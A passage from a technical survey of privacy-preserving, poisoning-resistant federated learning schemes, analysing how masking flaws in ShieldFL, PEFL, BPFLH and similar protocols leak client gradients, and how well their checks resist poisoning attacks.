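Even without a published model, server 2 gains one equation for length 1 from each client per round, while the number of unknowns stays the same. With 100 clients, it would have enough equations after 79 rounds for a linear classifier of 28 × 28-pixel digit images, which has 7,850 parameters. The 101,770-parameter digit network from the AegisFL experiments would take 1,018 rounds. Server 2 would probably need more rounds than this, because gradients from neighbouring rounds are similar and rounding errors would make the solution less accurate. For a model with many millions of parameters, this version of the attack looks impractical.

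The claim in Wu and colleagues' journal abstract that one server can access the clients' gradients in plaintext is true if a client helps the server. Whether a server can do this alone depends on the size of the model, the number of rounds and what the operator publishes.

### Two masks instead of one

The obvious repair is to hide the two vectors with different masks, which can still give the correct cosine. Wu and colleagues reject this repair because they wrongly believe that a correct cosine requires a shared mask, and they use that claim to justify replacing Paillier with fully homomorphic encryption.

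With a mask $r$ on the update and an independent mask $s$ on the reference, the brackets multiply out as before:

$$x \cdot y = (x+r)\cdot(y+s) - \sum_k s_k x_k - \sum_k r_k y_k - \sum_k r_k s_k.$$

Server 1 knows both masks, so every hidden number it must remove is again multiplied by a known one. Let $r$ be (5, −3) and $s$ be (−2, 4). Server 2 now sees (5.6, −2.2) and (−1.2, 4.6), and returns their encrypted inner product, −16.84. Server 1 subtracts 2.0 for the second mask times the update, 2.2 for the first mask times the aggregate, and −22 for the product of the two masks. This gives the correct value, 0.96. If server 2 subtracts the second masked vector from the first, it gets (6.8, −6.8) and learns nothing, because the two masks no longer cancel.

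This method predates ShieldFL by nine years. *Secure k-Nearest Neighbor Query over Encrypted Data in Outsourced Environments* (Elmehdwi, Samanthula and Jiang, 2013) used it to search encrypted medical records for the patients most similar to a new one. One party holds Paillier encryptions of 59 and 58, and the other holds the key. To multiply the two numbers, the first party adds masks of 1 and 3 under encryption. The second decrypts the sums, 60 and 61, multiplies them and returns 3,660 in encrypted form. The first party then subtracts 59 × 3, 58 × 1 and 1 × 3 under encryption, which leaves an encryption of 3,422. ShieldFL splits the key between the servers but uses the same masking.

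Wu and colleagues' argument goes wrong because they have server 2 divide by the lengths of the masked vectors. They claim that this gives the true cosine only when the masks are the same, but it is incorrect even then. In the shared-mask example, the cosine between (5.6, −2.2) and (5.8, −2.4) is 0.9998, while the true cosine is 0.96. Server 1 has to remove the mask's effect, and can do so, whether there is one mask or two.

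The repair adds about one exponentiation per coordinate, because server 1 has to multiply $x_k$ and $y_k$ by separate masks instead of adding them and multiplying the sum by a shared mask $r_k$. Each coordinate already needs five exponentiations, four for the partial decryptions and one for the removal, so the repair brings the total to six. Server 1 also has to generate and encrypt a second mask, but it can do that before the updates arrive.

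Independent masks also save enough work to more than make up for this. In ShieldFL, server 1 has to mask and send the reference again for every client, because the reference must carry the same mask as that client's update. With independent masks, it could mask and send the reference once per round for all clients. Apart from decrypting the reference once, the servers would then decrypt only one vector per client, so each coordinate would take four exponentiations instead of five. Server 1 would also send server 2 only about half as many masked coordinates. ShieldFL could therefore have avoided the leak and run slightly faster.

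A second set of random numbers would have been enough to prevent this leak in ShieldFL, though replacing Paillier may still be worthwhile for speed.

### PEFL's three shared masks

PEFL has the same kind of flaw in a worse form. Schneider and colleagues found that server 2, which they call the cloud platform, can read every update without help from anyone. Each of PEFL's three protocols reuses a mask, and each reuse reveals something different:

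- SecMed finds the median of each coordinate. Server 1 adds the same random number to that coordinate for all the clients, so server 2 learns how the clients differ from one another.
- SecPear computes the correlation between an update and the medians. Server 1 multiplies all of a client's coordinates by one random number, so server 2 learns their ratios.
- SecAgg combines the updates. Server 1 adds one random number to all of a client's coordinates, so server 2 learns their differences.

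Server 2 can recover the update by combining what it sees in SecPear and SecAgg. If SecPear multiplies the update (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and SecAgg adds 3 to each coordinate, Server 2 sees (3, 4) in SecPear and (3.6, 3.8) in SecAgg. The coordinates differ by 1 in SecPear and by 0.2 in SecAgg, so the multiplier must be 1/0.2 = 5. Dividing (3, 4) by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8).

Schneider and colleagues also give an attack that uses only SecMed and SecPear. If server 2 knows a single coordinate of one client's update, it can work out the mask that SecMed added there and read that coordinate for all the other clients. For each client whose value there isn't zero, it compares that value with the one from SecPear to get the client's multiplier, then divides by the multiplier to recover the rest of the update. They also suggest that server 2 could register as a client, which is where Wu and colleagues got the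 idea for ShieldFL.

Schneider and colleagues argue that PEFL can't simply switch to different masks, and they are right about the median. Suppose three clients have the values 1, 5 and 9. If server 1 adds 100 to each, the median of the masked values is 105, and subtracting 100 gives the correct answer, 5. If it adds 300, 100 and 200 instead, the masked values are 301, 105 and 209, and their median, 209, belongs to the client with the value 9. Separate masks change the order of the values, and subtraction can't restore it. Inner products don't have this problem, because the masks only add extra terms. Wu and colleagues make much the same argument about SecCos, but it doesn't apply there.

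### LSFL's single number

*LSFL* (2023) presents a lightweight scheme for edge computing, in which many small devices train a model together. Wu, Zhang and Luo found that the calculations between its two servers expose the updates in shifted form. Qin and colleagues trace this to the scheme's use of one mask for the whole gradient vector.

If a client's update is (0.6, 0.8) and the mask adds 7 to both coordinates, the server receives (7.6, 7.8). It can compute that the second coordinate is 0.2 larger than the first, but it can't yet recover the update. Even if the update had a million coordinates, the server would need only one more number, the mask, to recover all of them.

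That number may be easy to find. In a network whose first layer is fully connected, a pixel that is black in all of a client's images has a value of 0, so the gradients for its weights are also 0. The server would see the mask in those positions and could subtract it from the others. Even without such a pixel, one number is too little to hide a vector with a million coordinates. ShieldFL at least uses a different random number for each coordinate, so server 2 needs a whole vector from another source.

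Wu and colleagues blame the leaks in LSFL and ShieldFL on comparing many updates with the same reference, which they say makes it easy to design an insecure scheme. This may explain how the designers made the mistake, but reusing a reference is safe if every update has its own independent mask, as the repaired version of SecCos shows.

### Why a privacy proof can miss a shared mask

As in the norm check, neither masked vector, $x + r$ or $y + r$, reveals anything on its own, but together they reveal $x - y$. A proof that treats each message separately would miss this leak in SecCos, which is probably why ShieldFL's designers believed it was private.

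Elmehdwi and colleagues adopt the usual definition of security. Someone who knows only a party's input and output must be able to forge a record of everything that party sees during the protocol, and nobody must be able to distinguish it from a real one. SecCos fails this test because a forger who doesn't know the two vectors would have to make up two random ones, and their difference would consist of huge random numbers. In a real record, the difference consists of small numbers such as −0.2 and 0.2, so subtracting one vector from the other is enough to detect the forgery.

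PEFL shows that the record must also include every protocol that uses the same data. SecPear reveals an update's direction but not its length. SecAgg reveals the update with one unknown number added to it. Each is a serious leak by itself, but server 2 needs both to recover the exact update from a single client's messages.

Researchers are still finding flaws in schemes of this kind. In *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL*, Wu, Luo and colleagues report flaws in NSPFL, which was meant to keep updates private while checking the integrity of the data. Designers also still use ShieldFL as a benchmark for privacy. Qin and colleagues criticise LSFL for its shifted gradients, but promise privacy equivalent to ShieldFL's for their own scheme. ShieldFL isn't private under their threat model, which lets either server collude with clients. Their own scheme doesn't seem to share this flaw, because each client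 has its own mask.

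## Comparing directions by multiplying ciphertexts: PBFL and later schemes

A server that can multiply two encrypted vectors can compare their directions without giving another server a masked copy of either one, which avoids the leak in ShieldFL's SecCos. But some party usually still sees the similarity score, which reveals some information about the client's data. PBFL, Wu et al.'s scheme and the later designs differ mainly in who sees the scores and who could decrypt more than the scores.

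### PBFL's trusted gradient

*Privacy-preserving Byzantine-robust federated learning via blockchain systems* (PBFL) combines CKKS with FLTrust's rule. According to Chen and colleagues, the server computes a trusted gradient from a small clean dataset every round and normalises it to length 1. It checks that each client's encrypted update also has length 1 and weights the update by FLTrust's trust score. Wu and colleagues classify PBFL as a two-server scheme.

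Suppose a client's update is (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) and the trusted gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Multiplying them slot by slot gives an encryption of (0.35, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is the sum of these slots, 0.9. To add up slots it can't read, the server rotates the encrypted vector by two places and adds the result to the original, which gives (0.60, 0.30, 0.60, 0.30). It then rotates this new vector by one place and adds again, and every slot contains 0.90. Four slots take two rotations, and 4,096 slots take twelve.

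The server doesn't have to encrypt its own trusted gradient, so this multiplication would also work in Paillier. PBFL needs to multiply two encrypted values for the norm check, and again when it applies the weights if they are still encrypted. They probably are, because Chen and colleagues report that PBFL replaces negative cosines with 0 under encryption.

That replacement is hard because CKKS can only add and multiply, which gives it no direct way to test whether a number is negative. One standard workaround is to repeat the formula $x(3 - x^2)/2$, which pushes positive numbers towards 1 and negative ones towards −1. A cosine of 0.5 reaches 0.975 after three repetitions. A cosine of 0.1, which is quite possible for an honest client, takes eight repetitions to reach 0.998, and each one needs two multiplications in a row. A CKKS ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications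 before it needs bootstrapping, a slow procedure that refreshes it. Chen and colleagues say that PBFL may need bootstrapping for this reason. Their own scheme needs only two multiplications in a row, because its servers decrypt the scores before comparing them.

So PBFL seems to use a lot of computation to keep the cosines hidden, but the server can read the model. Chen and colleagues object that when organisations such as hospitals train together, only they should get the finished model. This exposure is hard to avoid under FLTrust's rule, since the server needs the current model to train on its clean data. A trusted client could compute the reference gradient instead, but the scheme would then depend on that client's honesty.

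### What the blockchain adds

A blockchain is a log that many machines copy and extend together, so nobody can change an old entry without being noticed. PBFL uses one to make the process transparent and to help enforce rules. Its stated aim is to reduce the influence of both the central server and malicious clients.

If the server has to post each round's result to a log, it can't send different models to different clients without leaving evidence. If the log also contains the encrypted updates and the weights, anyone can recompute the weighted sum on the ciphertexts without a key and compare it with the posted result. This works because adding ciphertexts and multiplying them by known numbers involve no randomness.

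An auditor can't repeat a decryption in the same way, because that requires the key, and can't repeat the server's training, because the server's clean data is private. For these steps, the log records only the results the server reported. The log also doesn't help the filter detect poisoned updates, since a blockchain stores poisoned and honest updates alike.

*Fantastyc* (2024) gets more assurance from a similar arrangement. Participants register through a blockchain, some of them as servers, and a minority of the servers may be Byzantine. The servers filter the updates, then run a protocol to certify the aggregate before sending it to the clients. The assurance comes from having several servers, most of them honest, while the blockchain mainly establishes who they are. Servers are a realistic threat. *Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Preserving and Robust Federated Learning in Edge Computing*,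 by Shen, Xu and colleagues, counts edge servers as well as clients among the parties that might poison a model.

Wu and colleagues list several general drawbacks of blockchains: delays while the machines agree on each entry, more storage, low throughput, and the openness of the stored data. If every client sends its update to every other client, traffic also grows with the square of the number of clients, from 90 messages for ten clients to 9,900 for a hundred. Wu and colleagues overstate this growth by calling it exponential. They are criticizing designs with no server, so their points apply less to PBFL.

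Openness is the most serious of these problems. If the log contains the encrypted updates, anyone with a copy can keep them indefinitely, and a single key leak years later would expose every update from every round. Posting a short fingerprint of each ciphertext instead would avoid this, but an auditor would then have to get the ciphertexts elsewhere.

### One key for every client

Wu and colleagues criticise PBFL for encrypting all the clients' data under the same key, which they say fails to protect clients from one another. How serious this is depends on who holds the secret key. If every client holds it in order to decrypt the aggregate, then any client that intercepts another's upload can read it. If the encrypted updates were also stored in a public log, every client could read them without intercepting anything.

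The criticism partly applies to Wu et al.'s own scheme, where server 1 can rebuild the one secret key with any client's help. (Their introduction also says that ShieldFL gives each client a unique key, which contradicts their own description of its setup, where the key centre broadcasts a single public key.)

### ESecCos: masking the product

Wu and colleagues replace SecCos with ESecCos, which masks the product of the two vectors instead of the vectors themselves. It works like their norm check:

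1. Server 1 multiplies each encrypted block of the update by the matching block of the encrypted reference.
2. It adds a random mask to each product.
3. It adds the masked blocks together into one ciphertext, partly decrypts it and sends it to server 2.
4. Server 2 finishes the decryption, adds up the slots and returns the total.
5. Server 1 subtracts the sum of all its masks, which leaves the cosine.

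With one real number per slot and two coordinates per block, the same two vectors as before give the products (0.35, 0.05) and (0.25, 0.25). The complex packing that broke the norm check would give wrong products here too. Adding the masks (3.10, −1.40) and (−5.20, 2.70) turns the products into (3.45, −1.35) and (−4.95, 2.95), and adding the two blocks gives (−1.50, 1.60). Server 2 sees only this pair and returns their sum, 0.10. The masks add up to −0.80, so server 1 computes 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90.

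Server 2 does the adding on decrypted numbers, so ESecCos needs no rotations.

In SecCos, server 2 could cancel the mask by subtracting one masked vector from the other, because both had the same mask. In ESecCos, it receives only one masked combination of the products of the update and the reference. Subtracting one client's result from another's doesn't cancel the masks, because each comparison has its own.

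As in the norm check, server 1 must use new masks every time. If it reused them and the model were small enough to fit in one block, server 2 could subtract one client's masked product from another's, which would leave the difference between their updates multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by the previous aggregate. Server 2 could then get the aggregate from any client and divide by it to recover the difference between the updates, the same leak as in ShieldFL.

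### What the proof covers

Wu and colleagues prove that, in the two servers' part of the round, neither server learns anything about the encrypted updates except the results of the norm checks and the cosines, as long as both follow the protocol and don't collude. To prove this, they replace the real data with random data one step at a time and argue that neither server could notice any of the replacements.

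One of these steps doesn't work as written, because it replaces the clients' updates with random vectors, whose cosines are close to 0 in high dimensions. Server 1 sees the cosines, so it would detect the change if they had all been around 0.3 before. In a sound proof, the real cosines would be given and only the messages would be simulated. This looks easy to repair, because server 2's reply is just the cosine plus a mask that server 1 already knows. Lu's proof for SRFed has the same gap, because it substitutes random models and assumes that the scores will look the same.

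More importantly, the theorem treats the cosines as permitted output. It can't tell us whether they are safe to reveal.

### When a server cheats

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server can falsify results. In the example, server 2 could return −0.90 instead of 0.10. Server 1 would then compute a cosine of −0.10 and couldn't detect the change. Server 2 can do this in every round to make the update of any client it chooses the poisonous baseline.

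Wu and colleagues also say that the updates stay private in this case, provided that the other server doesn't collude. That seems wrong if server 1 is the one that cheats. Server 2 can't see what it is decrypting, so server 1 can send it something else. For example, server 1 could multiply the encrypted update by (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of the reference, mask the result as usual and send it over. After removing the mask from server 2's reply, it would have 0.7, the first coordinate of the client's update.

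Each client normally takes part in one norm check and two comparisons per round. With 100 clients, a cheating server 1 could make 300 such queries per round, all about one stored update. It would need about 340 rounds to read a whole update for the 101,770-parameter digit network from the AegisFL experiments, and far fewer to read only the coordinates of most interest. This attack follows from the protocol as written but isn't a published result. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because it assumes that both servers follow the protocol. Preventing the attack would require server 1 to prove that each ciphertext it sends is a genuine masked product. Wu and colleagues mention such proofs but leave them for future work.

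### What a similarity score reveals

Even if everyone follows the protocol, server 1 learns each client's cosines. Written out for a reference $r$ and a client's update $g_i$ with $d$ coordinates, a cosine is

$$s_i = r_1 g_{i,1} + r_2 g_{i,2} + \dots + r_d g_{i,d}.$$

If the server knows $r$, this is one linear equation in $d$ unknowns, and it determines only the component of the update along $r$. The squared cosine is the fraction of the update's squared length that lies in this component, so with a cosine of 0.1 the fraction is 1%. The client sends a different update in the next round, so the new equation has new unknowns, although consecutive updates may be similar.

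Chen and colleagues use this kind of count to argue that their servers can't work out anything valuable about a client's model. The servers get at most five equations about each model, which has more than 8,192 unknowns. This shows that the servers can't solve for the whole model, but a server can sometimes learn something valuable without it.

The server may use a score only to check a guess about a client's data. Suppose a client trained on a single record and the server has a list of candidates. If the server knows the current model, it can compute each candidate's gradient and the cosine of that gradient with $r$. A client's score that is accurate to six decimals could then identify its record among thousands. Large batches make this much harder because the server would have to guess the whole batch.

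The server can also choose $r$ to learn about the hospitals' patients, since it supplies the clean data under FLTrust's rule. If it used only data from patients with one rare disease, the hospitals with the highest cosines would probably be the ones that treat that disease. PBFL prevents this if it does keep the cosines encrypted, which is a good argument for its approach despite the heavy computation.

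In Wu et al.'s scheme the reference is the previous aggregate, which server 1 holds only in encrypted form. Since server 1 knows neither vector in the products, it can't turn them into linear equations about an update. It still learns how closely each client's update aligns with the previous aggregate. A hospital with a low cosine in every round almost certainly has unusual patients, and server 1 knows which hospital it is. The comparison with the poisonous baseline also shows which clients resemble one particular client.

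That second comparison allows a more deliberate attack, because a client can arrange to be the baseline. Let $r$ be the previous aggregate, scaled to length 1, and let $p$ be any direction at right angles to it that the attacker wants to ask about. A malicious client sends

$$g_* = -0.6\,r + 0.8\,p.$$

Its cosine with $r$ is −0.6, which is probably the lowest, so it becomes the baseline. Server 1 then reads every client's cosine with $g_*$. If an honest client has a cosine of 0.5 with $r$ and −0.14 with $g_*$, its cosine with $p$ must be (−0.14 + 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.2. With the client's help, server 1 can therefore ask one question of its choice about every client in every round. At the moment this hardly matters, since the same two parties can rebuild the secret key and read everything. It would still work after the key distribution had been fixed, though. (This attack, too, follows from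 the rules and isn't a published one.)

The servers could reveal less by never reading the score. Nie and colleagues achieve this with their zero-knowledge proofs, which show the server only whether each client passes. However, they describe the models as masked by a shared random vector. If that means all clients add the same vector, the server can subtract one masked model from another and get the exact difference between the unmasked models, as in ShieldFL.

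### Who decrypts what in later schemes

In *Dual Defense*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption of two non-colluding servers as impractical and propose DDFed, which uses only one server. The table compares DDFed with the other schemes that decrypt their scores.

| Scheme | Who can decrypt | Who reads the scores | What the servers compare each client with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu et al. | The two servers together, or server 1 with a client | Server 1 | Previous aggregate, then the poisonous baseline |
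| DDFed | Every client | The server and all clients | Last layer of the previous global model |
| AegisFL | Server 2, for the clients' uploads | Both servers | Depends on the rule |
| SRFed | The server, but only functions the clients allow | The server | Each layer of the global model |
| PRoVeFL | All servers together | All servers, multiplied by a secret number | Depends on the rule |

In DDFed, the clients share one key pair, and the server has no secret key. The server computes the encrypted similarity scores and sends all of them to every client. Each client decrypts the scores and sends them back. Malicious clients may lie about the scores, so the server takes a majority vote, which is correct as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

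Two-server schemes fail if the servers collude, while DDFed fails if any client gives the server the secret key. The second failure seems more likely when the clients are hundreds of phones.

All the clients see all the scores, so the server perturbs the updates before comparing them. In the formula, the perturbation depends on the round but not on the client. If the server does add the same perturbation to every client's update, every score shifts by the same amount. A client can then compute its own true score, find the shift and correct the other clients' scores.

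Comparing only the last layer reduces computation, but a malicious client can send an honestly trained last layer and poison the earlier ones. The server also weights accepted clients by dataset size, which it can't verify.

**AegisFL.** Chen and colleagues noticed that most similarity measures can be built from the inner products, norms and means that server 2 decrypts. The distance, for instance, follows from

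$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b.$$

The operator can therefore change the detection rule without changing the encryption, which makes it harder for attackers to tailor an attack to one known rule. Different rules can give very different results for the same vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, but their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's mean first, is −1.

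A client can fake its norm by uploading two copies that don't match. To catch this, server 1 computes the encrypted inner product of each copy with a random vector, and server 2 checks that the two results match. If the copies contain (3.6, −4.8) and (0.1, −0.133) and the random vector is (2, 1), the results are 2.4 and 0.067, so the servers reject the client. The scheme assumes that every client is honest in the first round, because the first aggregate becomes the reference for the next round.

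Chen and colleagues can't compute the median of each coordinate, so they can't run PEFL's rule. They also had to alter FLAME, which limits how far each client's model may be from the current one. If the current model is 10, a client sends 12 and the limit is 1, FLAME moves the client's model to 11. Doing this mixes the encrypted current model into every new one and uses up another multiplication each round. Chen and colleagues instead multiply the client's whole model by the limit divided by the distance. In this example the result is 12 × 1/2 = 6, which is twice as far from 10 as the client's 12 was. They report that the altered rule resists attacks in their experiments, but it clearly doesn't keep models within the limit as FLAME's does. The servers could have kept FLAME's rule by refreshing the encrypted model, with much the same masked re-encryption that they already use to convert it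 to the clients' key.

FLAME also compares every pair of clients. With 30 clients, each one takes part in 29 comparisons, so the privacy argument's limit of five equations per client doesn't hold for this rule.

Lu's **SRFed** has one server and no key centre. Each client encrypts its model and gives the server a functional key for each layer. The key lets the server decrypt only the inner product of that layer with the same layer of the global model. The server divides each inner product by the norm of the global layer, groups the clients by their results and drops the group whose members agree least with one another. All the clients, including the dropped ones, then issue partial keys that together let the server decrypt the average of the remaining models.

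Each round, the server gets one equation per layer for each client. It also knows the reference quite well. The clients hide the global model by adding the same number to every parameter, but Lu requires this number to be much smaller than a typical parameter so that it doesn't disturb the grouping, and in the last round the clients add nothing.

More seriously, the score measures only the part of a client's model that lies along the global model, and SRFed has no norm check. If the global layer is (1, 0), an honest client might send (1, 0.1) and a malicious one (1, 50). Both score 1, so the server can't tell them apart, and averaging the malicious model with nine such honest ones gives (1, 5.09). The attacker needs to know only the global model, which every client knows.

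In PRoVeFL, Kasyap and colleagues give each server a share of the key, and every server must take part in decryption. The clients hold no shares, so a server can't rebuild the key with a client's help. The servers also jointly create a secret random number $r$, which none of them knows, and every client multiplies its update by $r$ under encryption. When the servers decrypt scores of, say, $0.9r$ and $0.3r$, they can see which is larger without learning the actual scores, $0.9$ and $0.3$.

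They can also see that one score is three times the other. If a client reveals its score to a server, the server can find $r$ and then all the other scores. Kasyap and colleagues recognise this and add a small random number to each result. But this number must be small enough to preserve the order of the scores, so a server that knows one score can still estimate the rest closely.

Some rules expose much more than scores. To run Krum, the servers decrypt $r^2(u_i - u_j)^2$ for every coordinate of every pair of updates $u_i$ and $u_j$. Taking square roots gives the same differences that ShieldFL leaked, except that their signs are missing and they are all scaled by the same factor.

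PRoVeFL's main advance is that the servers check one another's arithmetic. For each coordinate $u$ of its update, a client publishes a commitment $g^u$, where $g$ is a public element of a large finite group. For example, if $g = 2$ and the group uses remainders on division by 23, two clients with the values 3 and 4 publish 8 and 16. If a server reports a sum of 7, the others multiply 8 × 16 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, and check that $2^7$ also leaves 13. A similar test works for products. If any check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops.

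As published, the commitments would let anyone read every update, even though the updates are encrypted. Kasyap and colleagues argue that the commitments are safe because nobody can find $u$ from $g^u$ in a large group. That holds when $u$ is a huge random number, but a gradient coordinate rounded to 20 bits has only about a million possible values, so anyone can compute $g^u$ for all of them and find the one that matches the client's commitment. In the small example, computing the powers 2, 4 and 8 reveals the first client's value, 3. The usual remedy is to include a fresh random factor in each commitment, which hides small values, but the servers' checks would then have to account for those factors.

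## How well the checks stop attacks

Ma and colleagues tested ShieldFL on three datasets: MNIST (images of handwritten digits), KDDCup99 (records of network connections) and Amazon. In 2022 they reported that ShieldFL improved accuracy by 30 to 80% against two model poisoning attacks, with both IID and non-IID data.

The size of such a gain depends heavily on the comparison. In *BPFLH*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on MNIST with 100 clients and IID data, and had 30% of the clients tamper with their models. Plain averaging reached 18% accuracy and ShieldFL reached 98.5%, a gain of about 80 points. But the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each coordinate before averaging, reached 97.5% without comparing directions. When the same share of clients flipped labels instead, ShieldFL fell to 91.5%, while the coordinate-wise median stayed at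 98.3%. ShieldFL works much better than no defence, but these results don't show that it works better than simpler rules.

*Privacy-preserving Byzantine-robust federated learning via blockchain systems* reports that PBFL is robust on several datasets and matches FedSGD even with a small root dataset. FedSGD has no defence, so this match mainly shows that the checks do little harm to training. Later tests by other researchers are more informative about both schemes.

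### Eight attacks and up to 40% attackers

Qin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used 100 clients, of whom 10 took part in each round, and made up to 40% of them malicious. The clients trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes) and SVHN (photos of house numbers). The attackers used sign flipping, label flipping, Gaussian noise, scaling, Min-Max, Min-Sum, and two optimised attacks designed for Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. (Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks as most central.)

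Without attackers, most defences were about as accurate as plain averaging. Only FLTrust and Qin and colleagues' private version of it stayed stable under all eight attacks, even when 40% of clients were attackers. Most of the others (Krum, the trimmed mean, LSFL, ShieldFL and another private scheme, Split Aggregation) lost a lot of accuracy under at least one attack as the share of attackers rose, though not all under the same one.

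The sampling probably explains part of this result. If the server picks 10 clients at random from 100, of whom 40 are malicious, attackers will be the majority in about 15% of rounds. Krum and the trimmed mean can't work in those rounds, because the malicious updates are the typical ones. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, since the server computes the reference itself. ShieldFL can withstand a round in which six clients send identical sign-flipped updates if the previous aggregate still points the right way, but an attack that gets through also corrupts the reference for the next round.

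Some of the eight attacks are much weaker than they sound. Qin and colleagues describe a scaling attack in which malicious clients multiply their gradients by 6. They don't mention a backdoor in the training data, and without one, normalising turns the update back into an honest one. The two optimised attacks target other rules, and Min-Max and Min-Sum target distances. None of the eight attackers looks for the direction that would do the most damage while keeping a good trust score. Cao and colleagues ran such an attack on the unencrypted FLTrust rule, which is some reassurance, but Qin and colleagues didn't repeat it on their version.

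Their description of the experiments also doesn't mention non-IID data, which is where a trusted gradient should have the most trouble.

### An honest client that looks worse than an attacker

Suppose several hospitals train a model to tell apart three diseases, A, B and C. Before training, the model gives each disease a probability of one third. It has one adjustable number per disease, which raises or lowers that disease's probability for every patient. A hospital's gradient for each number is one third minus the share of its patients who have the corresponding disease.

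| Client | Labels A, B, C | Gradient | Cosine with a typical hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hospital | 50%, 40%, 10% | (−0.17, −0.07, 0.23) | 1 |
| Honest specialist clinic | 10%, 10%, 80% | (0.23, 0.23, −0.47) | −0.97 |
| Attacker, a typical hospital that relabels A as B | 0%, 90%, 10% | (0.33, −0.57, 0.23) | 0.18 |

The honest clinic's update points in almost exactly the opposite direction from a typical hospital's, while the attacker's update has a positive cosine similarity to the typical hospital's. If the previous aggregate matches the typical hospital's update, ShieldFL uses the clinic's update as the poisonous baseline and gives it no weight, while the attacker gets over 70% of a typical hospital's weight. With a trusted gradient in the typical hospital's direction, FLTrust also excludes the clinic but gives the attacker only 18% of a typical hospital's weight.

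A real model has many more parameters, and the clients' gradients agree on some of them, so the cosines are usually less extreme. But when a client's gradient disagrees with the others, a direction check still can't show whether the client has different patients or is sending a poisoned update.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on non-IID data. They divided each dataset among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.2, which leaves most clients with images from only a few classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

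| Rule | No attack | 30% label flipping | 30% model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.6 | 40.7 | 11.3 |
| Krum | 53.6 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| PEFL | 50.3 | 29.0 | 42.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 56.0 | 51.9 | 54.3 |
| FLTrust | 55.6 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| ShieldFL | 55.7 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| BPFLH | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 |

ShieldFL and FLTrust both prevent the collapse in accuracy that occurs with plain averaging. But each lowers accuracy by about 5 points when there are no attackers, and 30% attackers lower it by at most another 4, so in this test the defences reduced accuracy more than the attacks they let through. With IID data and no attackers, ShieldFL lowers accuracy by 3.8 points and FLTrust by 2.9.

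On an easier task, the defences can do worse than plain averaging. With 20% label flippers on non-IID MNIST, plain averaging reached 96.2% accuracy, ShieldFL 95.9% and FLTrust 94.4%. Someone who expects only a few label flippers and very uneven data might reasonably choose not to filter at all, but this would leave them exposed to model poisoning, which cut plain averaging's accuracy to 23% with 20% of clients attacking.

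### BPFLH compares sizes and ignores signs

BPFLH is a two-server CKKS scheme that Zhu and colleagues designed for non-IID data. It replaces the cosine with Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, a measure that ecologists use to compare how many of each species live in two places. Species counts can't be negative, so BPFLH takes the absolute value of every coordinate:

$$BC_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \big|\,|g_{i,k}| - |g_{j,k}|\,\big|}{\sum_k \big(|g_{i,k}| + |g_{j,k}|\big)}.$$

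The dissimilarity between two updates is 0 if their coordinates have the same sizes and 1 if they have no nonzero coordinates in common. The servers average each client's dissimilarity to all the others and exclude clients whose average is above a threshold. The servers don't have to choose a reference direction, so attackers can't corrupt one.

In the hospital example, the specialist clinic's dissimilarity to a typical hospital is 0.33 and the attacker's is 0.42, so BPFLH at least puts them in the right order. Ignoring signs seems a likely reason for the improvement. The honest updates (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of only 0.28, but their Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is 0. Zhu and colleagues instead credit comparing updates element by element, which is less convincing because cosine and Euclidean distance are also sums over elements.

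BPFLH ignores signs, so it can't detect a simple attack in which a client flips the sign of its whole update. The flipped update has a dissimilarity of 0 to the honest version. Zhu and colleagues tested label flipping and "model poisoning", which they describe only as malicious changes to the trained parameters, but they didn't report a test of sign flipping. Their proof of robustness doesn't cover sign flipping either, because it assumes that a harmful update must be much larger than an honest one.

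An attacker can also bypass the check. CKKS has no simple way to take an absolute value, so each client uploads two encrypted vectors, its update and the absolute values of its update. The servers run the check on the absolute values and then aggregate the update. The protocol doesn't verify that the two match, so a malicious client can send the absolute values of an honest update with any poisoned update, including one a thousand times too long.

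The threshold can also exclude honest clients. It is the median score plus $m$ standard deviations, where $m$ is between 0 and 1 and usually small. With eight typical hospitals, the clinic and the attacker, the threshold is below 0.20 for any such $m$, so BPFLH removes the clinic along with the attacker. If the scores of 100 honest clients follow a bell curve, between 16 and 50 of them will be above the threshold even when nobody is attacking. A client also loses reputation each time its score is above the threshold, and the server expels it once its reputation is negative, which might happen quickly to a clinic with unusual patients.

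None of this shows up in the overall accuracy, which was as high with BPFLH as with plain averaging when there was no attack. With 100 clients and ten classes, the server can probably exclude many clients and still have examples of every class.

The check also leaks the updates, in much the same way as ShieldFL's. To find the sign of each difference $|g_{i,k}| - |g_{j,k}|$, the first server multiplies all the differences between two clients by one random positive number and sends them to the second server, which holds the key. Say the differences are (0.2, −0.2) and the number is 5. The second server sees (1, −1), whose absolute values add up to 2. Later in the same protocol it decrypts the true total of the absolute differences, 0.4. Dividing 2 by 0.4 gives 5, and so the exact differences. If one client then reveals its update, the second server can compute the absolute values of everyone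 else's. (The bypass and this leak both follow from the protocol as written and aren't published attacks.)

### SRFed and the class that overall accuracy hides

Lu compared SRFed with ShieldFL, PBFL and four other methods on non-IID MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tests used 20 clients, up to half of them malicious. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients labelled every 0 as a 4 in MNIST, or every airplane as a deer in CIFAR-10. Besides overall accuracy, Lu measured source accuracy, the share of true 0s or airplanes that the final model classifies correctly.

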